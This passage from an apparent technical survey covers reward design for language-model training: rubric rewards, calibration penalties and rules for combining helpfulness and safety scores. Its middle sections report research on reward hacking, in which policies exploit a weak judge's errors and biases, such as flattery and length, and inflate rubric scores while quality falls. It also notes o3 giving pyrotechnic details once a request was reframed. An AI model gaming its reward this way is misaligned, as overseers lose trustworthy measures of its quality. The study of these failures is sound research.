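where $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are the log-ratios of the two sentences. This is the DPO loss for a pair of sentences, with the scores controlling how strongly each sentence counts.

Li and colleagues also trained a version that used only the helpfulness scores, which separates the effect of scoring sentences from the effect of scoring several qualities. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard.

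| Starting model | DPO | Sentences, helpfulness only | Sentences, five qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 29.4% | 29.8% | 30.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 25.9% | 26.7% | 27.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, trained only by imitation | 3.7% | not tested | 6.9% |

In the first two rows, the 95 per cent intervals extend about two points either way, so none of these differences is clear. Going from one quality to five added at most half a point. The gain in the last row is well outside its interval of about one point, which suggests that detailed scores help more when a model has had no earlier preference training. That model had no helpfulness-only run, so it is unclear whether the sentences or the qualities produced the gain.

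### From yes/no items to a score

Steps, functions and sentences divide a response by location. A rubric divides the judgement by content instead. It lists yes/no items, usually written for one prompt, and gives each a weight. If $c_j$ is 1 when a response satisfies item $j$ and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A rubric for the paracetamol question might have one critical item and two minor ones.

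| Item | Weight | Curt, accurate answer | Friendly, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the limit as four grams in 24 hours | 5 | yes | no |
| Sympathises with the user | 1 | no | yes |
| Suggests rest and water | 1 | no | yes |
| Score | | 5/7 = 0.71 | 2/7 = 0.29 |

With equal weights, the friendly answer would win by 0.67 to 0.33. The critical item is decisive only while its weight exceeds the sum of the others, so each minor item added makes the correct dose less important. Developers can avoid this by setting the score to zero whenever a critical item fails, one of the rules compared in the next section.

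Three binary items with these weights produce six possible scores, so a rubric gives graded feedback even though no judge used a scale. The rubric also makes groups with identical rewards less common, but this can reinforce bad answers. If all 16 sampled answers give a wrong dose, their scores can still differ on the sympathy and rest items, and GRPO will make the friendliest of the wrong answers more likely.

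### Training on rubrics

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this approach for medicine and science questions whose answers can't be checked automatically. Language models wrote a rubric for each of about 40,000 questions, based on a reference answer, with 7.5 items on average. For a question about treating a patient's acidosis with sodium bicarbonate, the rubric gave five points for the right formula, five for recommending about 150 milliequivalents in the first four hours, and four for explaining why the first correction should be partial.

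The team labelled items as essential, important, optional or pitfalls to avoid. One version checked each item separately and added up the results, with weights of 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. Two important items therefore outweigh an essential one, which is the problem described above. Another version, which the team calls implicit, showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single score from 1 to 10. The implicit version performed best overall.

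The main test was HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. The criteria carry different weights, so a HealthBench score is itself a rubric score. The table compares seven-billion-parameter Qwen models trained with different rewards and tested on 1,000 held-out conversations. All the rubric rewards in the table are implicit.

| What the judge saw in training | HealthBench score |
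|---|---|
| Question and response only | 23.9% |
| Also a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Also a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Also a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Also a rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

The 12-point difference between the first and fourth rows overstates what rubrics contribute, because the plain judge was not given the reference answer. The advantage over a judge that had the reference answer is 4.2 points. A rubric written without a reference still added 8.1 points to the plain judge's score, so listing criteria helps by itself.

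HealthBench may also favour policies trained on rubrics, because it rewards covering listed items. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini judged responses both in training and in the HealthBench evaluation, so a policy could have learned what that judge accepts. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, avoids both problems. The implicit version's relative improvement over the plain score was up to 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, compared with up to 31 per cent on HealthBench.

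### How policies exploit the judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether policies learn to satisfy the judge without satisfying the rubric. They trained the same Qwen model on medical and science rubrics with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies checked the same items. Among the items that the training judge had started accepting since the previous checkpoint, the team measured the share that all three models rejected.

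| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Most of the apparent new progress was therefore false by the end of training with the weak judge. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

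The wrongly accepted items fell into three groups of similar size. In the largest, the response met only some of an item's requirements. For example, an item might ask for the dose limit and the reason for it, and the judge would accept the limit alone. In another group, the judge credited something the response had only implied. In the remaining group, it accepted text that was on the right topic but did not make the required point. Both judges made these mistakes in almost the same proportions, although the weak judge made about seven times as many.

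Other exploits target the judge's biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length, and describes a testbed that gives the judge known biases to study how they lead to reward hacking.

### How policies exploit the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues found a second problem, which a perfect judge would not solve. They compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the model it started from. Three frontier judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts. When they assessed overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent.

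Without the rubric, the judges scored five qualities from 1 to 7. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. Model judges often give long answers higher scores, so the higher overall score for the original model's shorter answers is fairly strong evidence that training reduced quality.

The likely cause is that about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9 per cent rewarded the absence of errors or unwanted content. A policy can meet more of the presence criteria by writing more, and its responses did become longer and contain more incorrect claims. The team acknowledges that the evidence is a correlation from single training runs. HealthBench has a similar imbalance, with 76 per cent of its weight on presence,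 so a rising HealthBench score does not rule out this kind of decline.

### Replies to rubric exploitation

Adding more negative items could help, but they are hard to write. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the pitfall items from their rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2 per cent. They suggest that language models are poor at predicting which mistakes a policy will make. A test that mostly rewards responses for including the right content would also show little of any benefit from such items.

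In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly leave out 30 to 50 per cent of the rubric items at each training step, so the policy cannot rely on any one of them being rewarded. They score all responses to a prompt on the same remaining items, which keeps the scores comparable. A rubric may ask for the same thing in several items. If three items are near-duplicates, dropping half the items independently would remove all three only one time in eight. A second version therefore groups similar items and drops them together.

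The team trained Qwen models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an independent check. The table shows Claude's scores for an eight-billion-parameter model on new test sets.

| Training | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About half the items dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

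Dropping items slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, a developer who trained on the full rubric and stopped at the peak would have a better model than one who dropped half the items and kept going. Knowing when to stop is difficult because the training judge's score keeps rising after quality has begun to fall, and the independent judge costs 20 times as much as the training judge.

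Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no second judge. They sample responses with the rubric in the policy's prompt, then compare how likely the policy is to write those responses with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as training succeeds. In all four main runs, this measure came closest to its best value within 100 steps of the point where the three frontier judges' scores peaked. It cannot detect flaws in the rubric, because it uses responses written to the rubric as the ideal.

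*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) recommends prioritizing rubric items that a program can verify and, for each remaining item, showing the judge only the evidence it needs. The results with function tests support the first recommendation, because a model judge's errors in that setting cancelled the benefit of more detailed labels.

### Making "I don't know" worthwhile

The rewards described so far depend only on what a response contains, not on how sure the policy was. Suppose a policy has probability $p$ of answering a question correctly. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, guessing earns $p$ on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Abstaining is never better than guessing, however small $p$ is, so training teaches the policy to guess.

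Suppose instead that abstaining still earns 0 but a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a confidence level the developer chooses. Answering then earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if $p$, the policy's chance of being right, exceeds $t$, so the policy does best by answering in that case and abstaining otherwise. A wrong answer loses 1 point at $t=0.5$, 9 points at $t=0.9$ and 99 points at $t=0.99$. A policy that is 80 per cent sure of the paracetamol limit would gain an average of 0.6 points by answering at $t=0.5$ but lose an average of 1 point at $t=0.9$.

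The penalty gives the reward three possible values instead of two, which also helps when no response in a group is correct. If 15 responses are wrong and one abstains, a 0/1 reward gives all 16 zero, and GRPO gets no training signal from the group. With the penalty, the abstention scores above the group average and becomes more likely. But if the policy starts abstaining every time on a hard question, its rewards are all equal again, and it never produces a correct answer for training to reinforce.

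Developers also have to choose $t$ in advance. A high threshold suits questions about doses, but would make the policy abstain needlessly in a quiz.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A policy could instead give its best answer together with a probability $q$ that the answer is right, and leave the threshold to the user. The Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to assess forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, subtracting the Brier score from the usual reward gives

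$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

For a policy that is right with probability $p$, the average reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)\,q^2$$

Its slope with respect to $q$ is $2(p-q)$, so the reward rises until $q$ reaches $p$ and then falls. The policy does best by stating its true probability of being right. A policy that is right 80 per cent of the time earns 0.64 if it states 80 per cent, 0.60 if it states 100 per cent and 0.55 if it states 50 per cent.

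With honest confidence, the average reward simplifies to $p^2$, which grows with accuracy, so the policy gains nothing by choosing a worse answer that it can be surer about. With the Brier score alone, a policy would get a perfect score by giving a deliberately absurd answer with zero confidence, while an honest answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right would lose 0.24 on average. Some other measures of calibration fail even when added to the correctness reward. If a logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, an honest answer with a 30 per cent chance of being right would earn −0.31 on average, and the absurd answer would earn 0.

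When the policy's stated confidence matches its accuracy, its expected reward is the square of that confidence, so it also benefits from distinguishing its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones. If it is right 60 per cent of the time and always states 60 per cent, its average reward is 0.36. If it instead states 90 per cent for half its answers and 30 per cent for the other half, and is right at those rates, its overall accuracy is the same but its average reward is 0.45.

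The Brier reward is closely related to the penalty for errors. Multiplying that rule by $1-t$ leaves its threshold unchanged, and a right answer then earns $1-t$ while a wrong one costs $t$. Suppose each response is scored at every threshold from 0 to 1 and counts as an answer wherever $t$ is below the stated confidence $q$. The totals are

$$\int_0^q (1-t)\,dt = q-\frac{q^2}{2} \quad\text{if right}, \qquad -\int_0^q t\,dt = -\frac{q^2}{2} \quad\text{if wrong}$$

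which are exactly half of $R$ in each case. Rewarding honest confidence thus amounts to applying the penalty at every threshold at once.

Scoring stated confidence also gives GRPO a training signal when every response passes or every response fails. A wrong answer receives a reward of −0.81 at a stated confidence of 90 per cent and −0.04 at 20 per cent, so a group of 16 failures trains the policy to state lower confidence but provides no information about the correct answer. These derivations describe the best possible policy, and do not guarantee that training will find it or that a policy can judge its own reliability on unfamiliar questions.

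### Several checks or one overall score

The success of the implicit rubric complicates the case for binary checks. Its judge gave one overall score, like the plain judge, and differed only in having a list of criteria. The benefit in those experiments therefore came from writing the criteria down, and adding up separate verdicts brought no further improvement. Gunjal and colleagues also found that a fixed list of general criteria, such as whether a response is concise, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

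Separate checks have a clearer advantage when something more reliable than a judge's opinion can decide each one, such as a test for a function. They also show a developer which requirement a policy is failing or exploiting, which a single score hides. A list of criteria is particularly useful for weak judges, even if they return only one score. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics made judges of every size more accurate, with the largest gains for small ones.

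An overall score is better than a rubric at catching faults that nobody thought to list. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, only the judges without a rubric detected that the answers had become long and less accurate. Developers who train on a rubric therefore have good reason to keep an overall score for evaluation and leave it out of the reward, so that the policy does not learn to exploit it too.

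## Rules for combining scores on several criteria

A scalarisation is a rule that turns several scores into one number, such as the weighted average used to compute a rubric score. The choice of rule determines which failures a policy can offset with high scores on other criteria.

In the table, $h$ is a response's helpfulness and $s$ is its safety. The developer sets the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and the minimum safety level $t$. The best attainable scores are $h^*$ and $s^*$.

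| Rule | Formula | What the scales must mean | Can one criterion make up for another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $w_1h+w_2s$ | A point of one is worth a fixed number of points of the other | Yes, at a constant rate |
| Minimum | $\min(h,s)$ | A 4 for helpfulness is as good as a 4 for safety | No |
| Chebyshev | $-\max\big(w_1(h^*-h),\,w_2(s^*-s)\big)$ | Shortfalls from the best score are comparable | No |
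| Product | $h\cdot s$ | Zero means worthless | Partly, but nothing makes up for a zero |
| Threshold | $h$ if $s\ge t$, otherwise 0 | Safety scores only need to fall on the right side of $t$ | Not below $t$ |
| Strict priority | Compare $s$, and use $h$ only to break ties | Only the order of scores matters | No |
| Constraint on the average | Maximise average $h$ while average $s\ge t$ | Differences in safety are meaningful | A safe response can make up for an unsafe one |

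A rubric that scores zero whenever a critical item fails uses the threshold rule. Developers can also use a threshold to make one reward depend on another, such as counting friendliness only when the dose is correct. A drawback of strict priority (lexicographic ordering) is that the lower-ranked criterion hardly ever affects the result when scores are finely graded, because exact ties are rare.

The choice of rule matters only when criteria conflict. HelpSteer2's grades for helpfulness and correctness are so correlated that most rules would rank its responses in nearly the same order. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, suggest treating a low or negative rank correlation between separate rewards as a sign of conflict.

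### One example under each rule

Suppose a user asks how a poison works, and the policy can give three answers. Answer A gives full, dangerous detail and scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. Answer B refuses and scores 0 for helpfulness and 10 for safety. Answer C gives a general explanation with a little too much detail and scores 4 on both.

No weighted sum selects C. If helpfulness has weight $w$ and safety $1-w$, A scores $10w$, B scores $10(1-w)$ and C scores 4. At least one of A and B always scores 5 or more. Equal weights would select C only if its two scores added up to more than 10, as they would at (6, 6). The minimum and the product both select C at its actual scores of (4, 4), because A and B each have a zero.

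The result changes again if the policy may alternate between responses. A policy that gives A and B half the time each averages 5 for helpfulness and 5 for safety, which beats C on both criteria. The table shows the results when a developer applies the rule to each response and then averages the scores, and when the developer first averages each criterion across responses and then applies the rule.

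| Rule | A | B | C | Even mix of A and B, each response scored | Even mix of A and B, average scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights of 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Chebyshev, equal weights of 1, best scores of 10 | −10 | −10 | −6 | −10 | −5 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 25 |
| Threshold, safety at least 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

Only the weighted sum gives the mix the same value whether the rule is applied to each response or to the average scores. Under the other rules, C is best if every response has to be acceptable, and the mix is best if only the average does. Safety usually requires scoring each response, because refusing one user does not protect another who has received a lethal dose. Averages make more sense for quantities that add up across users, such as computing time.

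A constraint on the average can give a worse result than an even mix. If average safety must be at least 3, the most helpful policy gives A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. Its average helpfulness is 7, but every A response has a safety score of zero.

The product also has a weakness, because its ranking can depend on where the scale starts. Adding 10 points to every score would leave a weighted sum's ranking unchanged, but the products would become 200 for A and 196 for C, so A would win.

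With the drift penalty, the policy still favours the answers each rule scores highest, but it also gives the others some probability. If the reference model gives each answer a probability of one third and $\beta=1$, the best policy under equal weights gives A and B 42 per cent each and C 16 per cent. With the minimum as the reward, C gets 96 per cent.

### The dispute over a single reward

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that maximising a reward is enough to account for intelligence and its associated abilities. Their reward was a single number, which they said could represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied that an agent with conflicting aims needs a separate reward for each. They pointed out that no weighted sum ranks outcomes like C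 first, because they lie in a dent in the Pareto front, and that a single number cannot represent strict priority of one aim over another.

Both objections are weaker when the rule applies to individual responses. A developer can use the minimum or the product of each response's scores as its reward instead of a weighted sum, and C then wins. No single number can reproduce strict priority if scores are continuous, but with whole-number grades from 0 to 10, the reward $11s+h$ does so exactly. More generally, one number per response can express any consistent ranking of a finite set of responses. That is the best argument for a single reward, along with the fact that every training step must move the policy in one direction, so something has to settle the trade-off.

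The case for separate rewards is strongest when the goal concerns averages. Suppose a developer wants to maximize the lower of average helpfulness and average safety, and an even mix of answers A and B achieves this. Without a drift penalty, no fixed reward per response makes that mix the unique best policy. If A and B have equal rewards, every mix ties, including A alone. If one has a higher reward, the policy does best by giving only that answer. Training therefore has to track both averages and adjust the trade-off as they change.

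Vamplew and colleagues also argue that separate rewards help an agent adapt. An agent that observes every component can learn about goals it is not currently pursuing and switch quickly if priorities change, which it would have no basis for doing if it saw only the total.

### Preferences that form a cycle

Some ways of judging several criteria do not produce a consistent ranking. Suppose three responses have the following scores for accuracy, clarity and tone, and a judge comparing any two prefers the one that scores higher on more criteria.

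| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Response Y beats response X on clarity and tone, Z beats Y on accuracy and tone, and X beats Z on accuracy and clarity. Each response therefore loses to one of the others by two criteria to one. No reward function can reproduce these verdicts, because X's reward would have to be higher than Z's, Z's higher than Y's, and Y's higher than X's. A Bradley-Terry model trained equally on all three pairs would give the responses equal rewards and predict that each has a 50 per cent chance of winning any comparison, even if the judge gave the same verdict on each pair every time.

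Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, train policies with a reward model that can represent such cycles. It gives each response $i$ a pair of coordinates $(a_i, b_i)$ in each of $k$ subspaces, and compares responses $i$ and $j$ in each subspace with the score

$$s(i,j) = b_i a_j - a_i b_j$$

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of each score. The model adds the scores from all the subspaces, with weights $\lambda$ that depend on the prompt, and applies the logistic function to the sum to get the probability that $i$ beats $j$.

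With one subspace, the responses lie on a circle, and $s(i,j)$ is the sine of the angle from $j$ to $i$. A response therefore beats any other that is less than half a turn behind it. If X, Y and Z are a third of a turn apart, each beats one of the others with a score of 0.87 and loses to the other by the same amount. At $\lambda=5$, the model predicts each of the judge's three verdicts with 99 per cent confidence.

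A policy update still needs a number for each response. The method, GPRL, samples eight responses to a prompt and averages each response's scores against the others within each subspace. It rescales these averages to the same spread, adds them up with the weights $\lambda$, and uses the total in place of the usual GRPO advantage. In a group of only X, Y and Z, every response would average zero, so training would treat the cycle as a tie.

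The subspaces have no labels, but Umer and colleagues report that when they used three, the subspaces roughly separated helpfulness from verbosity, accuracy from fluency and safety from directness. During training, a monitor checks whether the differences between responses are concentrating in one subspace. If they are, it lowers that subspace's weight and strengthens the drift penalty.

The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it on four chat benchmarks. The AlpacaEval figures are length-adjusted win rates.

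| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3% | 0.9% | 7.90 | 35.9 |
| SimPO | 44.7% | 1.0% | 8.03 | 37.1 |
| GRPO, Bradley-Terry rewards | 41.9% | 0.8% | 7.69 | 35.4 |
| GPRL | 56.5% | 1.3% | 8.33 | 38.0 |

GPRL has a large lead on AlpacaEval, and its answers were also shorter than GRPO's. But GRPO's scores come from the third pass over the data, after its performance had peaked, so the table overstates GRPO's disadvantage.

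The results also do not show that modelling cyclic preferences caused the gain. None of the main experiments tests how well the model predicts such preferences. GPRL scored 44.2 per cent on AlpacaEval with one subspace, which is enough to represent a cycle, and 56.5 per cent with three. Two older training methods did slightly worse with the cyclic reward model than with a Bradley-Terry one. Rescaling all the subspaces together instead of separately lowered the score by about four points, and switching off the monitor lowered it by 3.7. The evidence therefore favours keeping several quality signals separate and balancing them during training, whether or not people's preferences are cyclic.

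### A cost limit in place of a fixed weight

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) sets a limit on harm and adjusts the weight given to harm during training. Crowdworkers compared responses for helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Separating the questions raised agreement between workers from 61.7 per cent for a single overall preference to 69.0 per cent for helpfulness and 66.5 per cent for safety.

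The team trained a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model $C$ on the safety data. The safety labels gave the cost model a meaningful zero, with harmful responses above it and harmless ones below. The ideal was to maximise reward while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. Because that is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead and solved

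$$\min_\theta\,\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\Big[-\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]+\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]+d\big)\Big]$$

The constant $d$ sets how strict the limit is. The multiplier $\lambda$ weights harm, rising while the average cost is over the limit and falling once it is under. At any moment, training maximises the weighted sum $R-\lambda C$.

After three rounds of data collection and training, the share of harmful responses from Alpaca-7B on the team's test prompts fell from 53.1 to 2.5 per cent, and human judges also rated the model more helpful. Each round after the first added prompts that had made the previous model fail, so the constraint accounts for only part of the improvement.

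A separate experiment better isolates the effect of the constraint. The team trained policies with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 and below or 5 and above improved one criterion but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than the adjustable weight, according to GPT-4. Some of that advantage may come from finding a better weight, since a policy trained until $\lambda$ settles is also close to the best policy for a weight fixed at that value. The main benefit for a developer is that a limit on harm is easier to choose than a relative weight for two models' scores.

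### Average safety and unsafe responses

A limit on the average cost allows the trade seen in the mix of A and B. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the policy meets the limit even though the second response is unsafe.

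To fix this, they replace the cost in the penalty with $\max(C,0)$. The safe response then contributes zero instead of −10, which raises the average to 2.5. The penalty disappears only when no response has a positive cost. In practice, the algorithm trains on reward alone for safe responses and on reward minus weighted cost for unsafe ones.

Peng and colleagues tested both versions on a model whose average cost was already under the limit, though nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with the average constraint did not make the model safer, but training with the rectified penalty reduced the number of unsafe responses.

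Other researchers have kept a constraint but strengthened it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit, and proposes a method with a probabilistic guarantee. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a later method that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the mean. All of these methods depend on the cost model being right. In the third round, Safe RLHF's cost model correctly classified 86 per cent of responses as safe or unsafe, so a policy with no positive costs could still produce harmful answers.

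### Adding rewards so that every criterion counts

Raw Bradley-Terry rewards are awkward to add because an excellent score on one criterion can offset a poor one on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, transform each reward before adding it:

$$u(x,y)=\sum_i \log\sigma\big(r_i(x,y)-r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Here $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the reward of a reference response that is just good enough on criterion $i$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\sigma(r_i-r_i^{\text{ref}})$ is the probability that a judge would prefer the response to that reference. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the logarithm of their product, so it gives the log probability that the response is good on every criterion. This is the product rule applied to probabilities, which have the meaningful zero that the rule needs.

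Suppose one response has a 90 per cent chance of being good on each of two criteria, and another has chances of 45 and 99 per cent. The raw rewards relative to the references are 2.2 and 2.2 for the balanced response and −0.2 and 4.6 for the lopsided one. Both pairs sum to 4.4, so adding the rewards gives the two responses the same score. Multiplying the probabilities instead gives 0.81 for the balanced response and 0.45 for the lopsided one. With this rule and a drift penalty of 1, training multiplies the odds of the balanced response over the lopsided one by 1.8.

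The transformation also limits the benefit of improving a response that is already good. Raising the chance of beating the reference from 99 to 99.9 per cent makes a response about ten times as likely with raw rewards, but only 1.01 times as likely after the transformation. This reduces the incentive to pursue high scores that the reward model may have got wrong.

The multiplication is valid only if judgements on different criteria are independent once the prompt and response are fixed. They are not independent if, for example, judges who find a medical warning unhelpful also tend to consider it unnecessary for safety. The combined score also depends on the reference chosen for each criterion. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that" for harmlessness and the 85th percentile of the starting model's own answers to each prompt for helpfulness. With these references,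 a response that is clearly safer than a refusal gains almost nothing from becoming safer still, while most answers can gain plenty from becoming more helpful.

In experiments with a small PaLM 2 model trained to be both helpful and harmless, the transformed sum did substantially better than the raw sum at every strength of drift penalty, according to a separate evaluator model. The raw sum usually sacrificed one criterion, and its results got worse as the policy moved far from its starting point.

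### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

OpenAI simply multiplied the scores when training GPT-5. Its earlier models had learned a binary rule to comply with acceptable prompts and refuse the rest. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows that this rule was brittle. OpenAI's o3 refused to explain how to ignite a pyrotechnic material from a distance, but gave full details when the same request sounded more like an engineering question.

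The replacement, safe-completion training, grades the response instead of the prompt. One reward model scores compliance with the safety policy, $s$, and another scores helpfulness, $h$, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

$$r = h\cdot s$$

A severe violation gets $s=0$ and a minor one gets a score between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a safe alternative. Suppose full instructions score $h=1$ and $s=0$, a bare refusal scores $h=0.1$ and $s=1$, and a general explanation scores $h=0.6$ and $s=1$. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the policy learns to give the general explanation. With an equally weighted average, the dangerous instructions would earn 0.5, nearly as much as the refusal's 0.55.

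Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness within strict safety constraints, but multiplying the scores does not impose a strict constraint. A fully detailed answer with a borderline safety score of 0.7 would earn 0.7 overall and beat the general explanation. Helpfulness can outweigh a violation unless the grader scores safety at or near zero.

The team compared refusal training and safe-completion training on two otherwise matched models. Three to five people judged each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. The team also compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, but these models differ in many ways besides their training method.

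| Human judgement | Matched, refusal | Matched, safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful than the other model | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining failures were also less serious. In the matched comparison, safe-completion training cut by a third the share of responses that people rated clearly unsafe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automatic grader put 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses in the two most harmful of four categories, compared with 42.7 per cent for o3.

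These results support replacing the binary rule with graded scores, but they provide little evidence for multiplying the scores, because no experiment replaced the product with a sum or a threshold. The new method also taught the model by example to choose between a full answer, a partial one and a refusal with alternatives. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, but some of this gain follows from the grading, because the automatic grader's instructions gave a bare refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with useful alternatives a higher one.

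### Weights from the spread of ratings

Once there are many safety rules, setting each weight by hand becomes impractical. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, calculate the weights from how widely each rule's ratings vary. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rate responses on ten rules, such as avoiding discrimination and protecting privacy. For each rule $k$, they measured the entropy of its ratings and set its weight:

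$$H_k=-\sum_z p_k(z)\log p_k(z),\qquad w_k=\frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

Here $p_k(z)$ is the share of responses that received rating $z$. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. The constant $\tau$, which they set to 2, controls how strongly entropy lowers the weight. A rule with an entropy of 0.5 gets 1.65 times the weight of one with an entropy of 1.5.

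The method is based on the observation that rules with higher entropy were worse at picking the response that people preferred, with correlations of −0.84 and −0.96 on two safety datasets. Each correlation comes from only ten rules, all rated by a model.

| Weights on the ten rules | RewardBench safety accuracy |
|---|---|
| One rule at random | 76.4% |
| Random weights | 84.2% |
| Equal weights | 85.5% |
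| Weights from a trained network | 86.0% |
| ENCORE | 88.5% |

ENCORE beat equal weights by three points without additional training, and by 5.4 points with a different base model. In the main test, most of the gain came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4 to 91.9 per cent.

Entropy is an imperfect measure of reliability, because two rules whose yes/no ratings are always correct can have different entropies. If half of the responses break one rule and 2 per cent break the other, the entropies are 0.69 and 0.10, so the frequently broken rule gets about a quarter less weight even though its ratings are just as accurate. Li, Chen and colleagues prove that training would give almost no weight to a rule with maximum entropy, but they define such a rule as one that does not rate better responses higher, so they assume the link between entropy and inaccuracy rather than prove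 it.

### Who sets the weights

ENCORE's weights do not measure how much each rule matters, because a rule can be rated reliably and still be trivial. Other systems choose their weights for various reasons. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, trained models with GRPO on politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, all with a weight of 1, so a tenth of a point of politeness counted as much as a tenth of a point of safety. They planned to raise the weight on safety if the trained model failed a check on sensitive prompts, but it passed. Adjusting a weight until the model behaves acceptably at least bases it on the outcome, which setting all weights equal does not.

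Developers can also fit the weights to a benchmark, as Nvidia's team did for HelpSteer2, or to comparisons, as ArmoRM does. Fitting to a benchmark risks overfitting the reward to that test. Weights learned from comparisons reflect how annotators traded one criterion against another, and the annotators may only have been following their instructions. For example, weights fitted to the training data from InstructGPT's contractors would put helpfulness first.

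Rules without explicit weights still require developers to decide how to balance the criteria. In Safe RLHF, they do this by setting the limit $d$ and choosing the 14 categories of harm, and in the log-sigmoid method by choosing the reference responses. Bao and colleagues argue that hard limits on safety, legality and privacy should come before any trade-off, though someone still has to set those limits. They also argue that where people affected by a system legitimately disagree, developers should preserve several positions, adapt to the context or involve those people in the decision.

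With OpenAI's product rule, that decision depends largely on the written policy behind the safety score. The earlier policy ruled out anything resembling advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The test under the new policy is whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harm, so a broad overview of how thieves steal cars is now acceptable. A response that would have received no reward under the old policy can now receive a high one, even though the formula is the same.

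## Training on several rewards at once

A developer who has chosen a rule for combining scores still has to train with it, and the training algorithm can change what the rule does. GRPO, for example, converts the rewards of the $G$ responses in a group into advantages:

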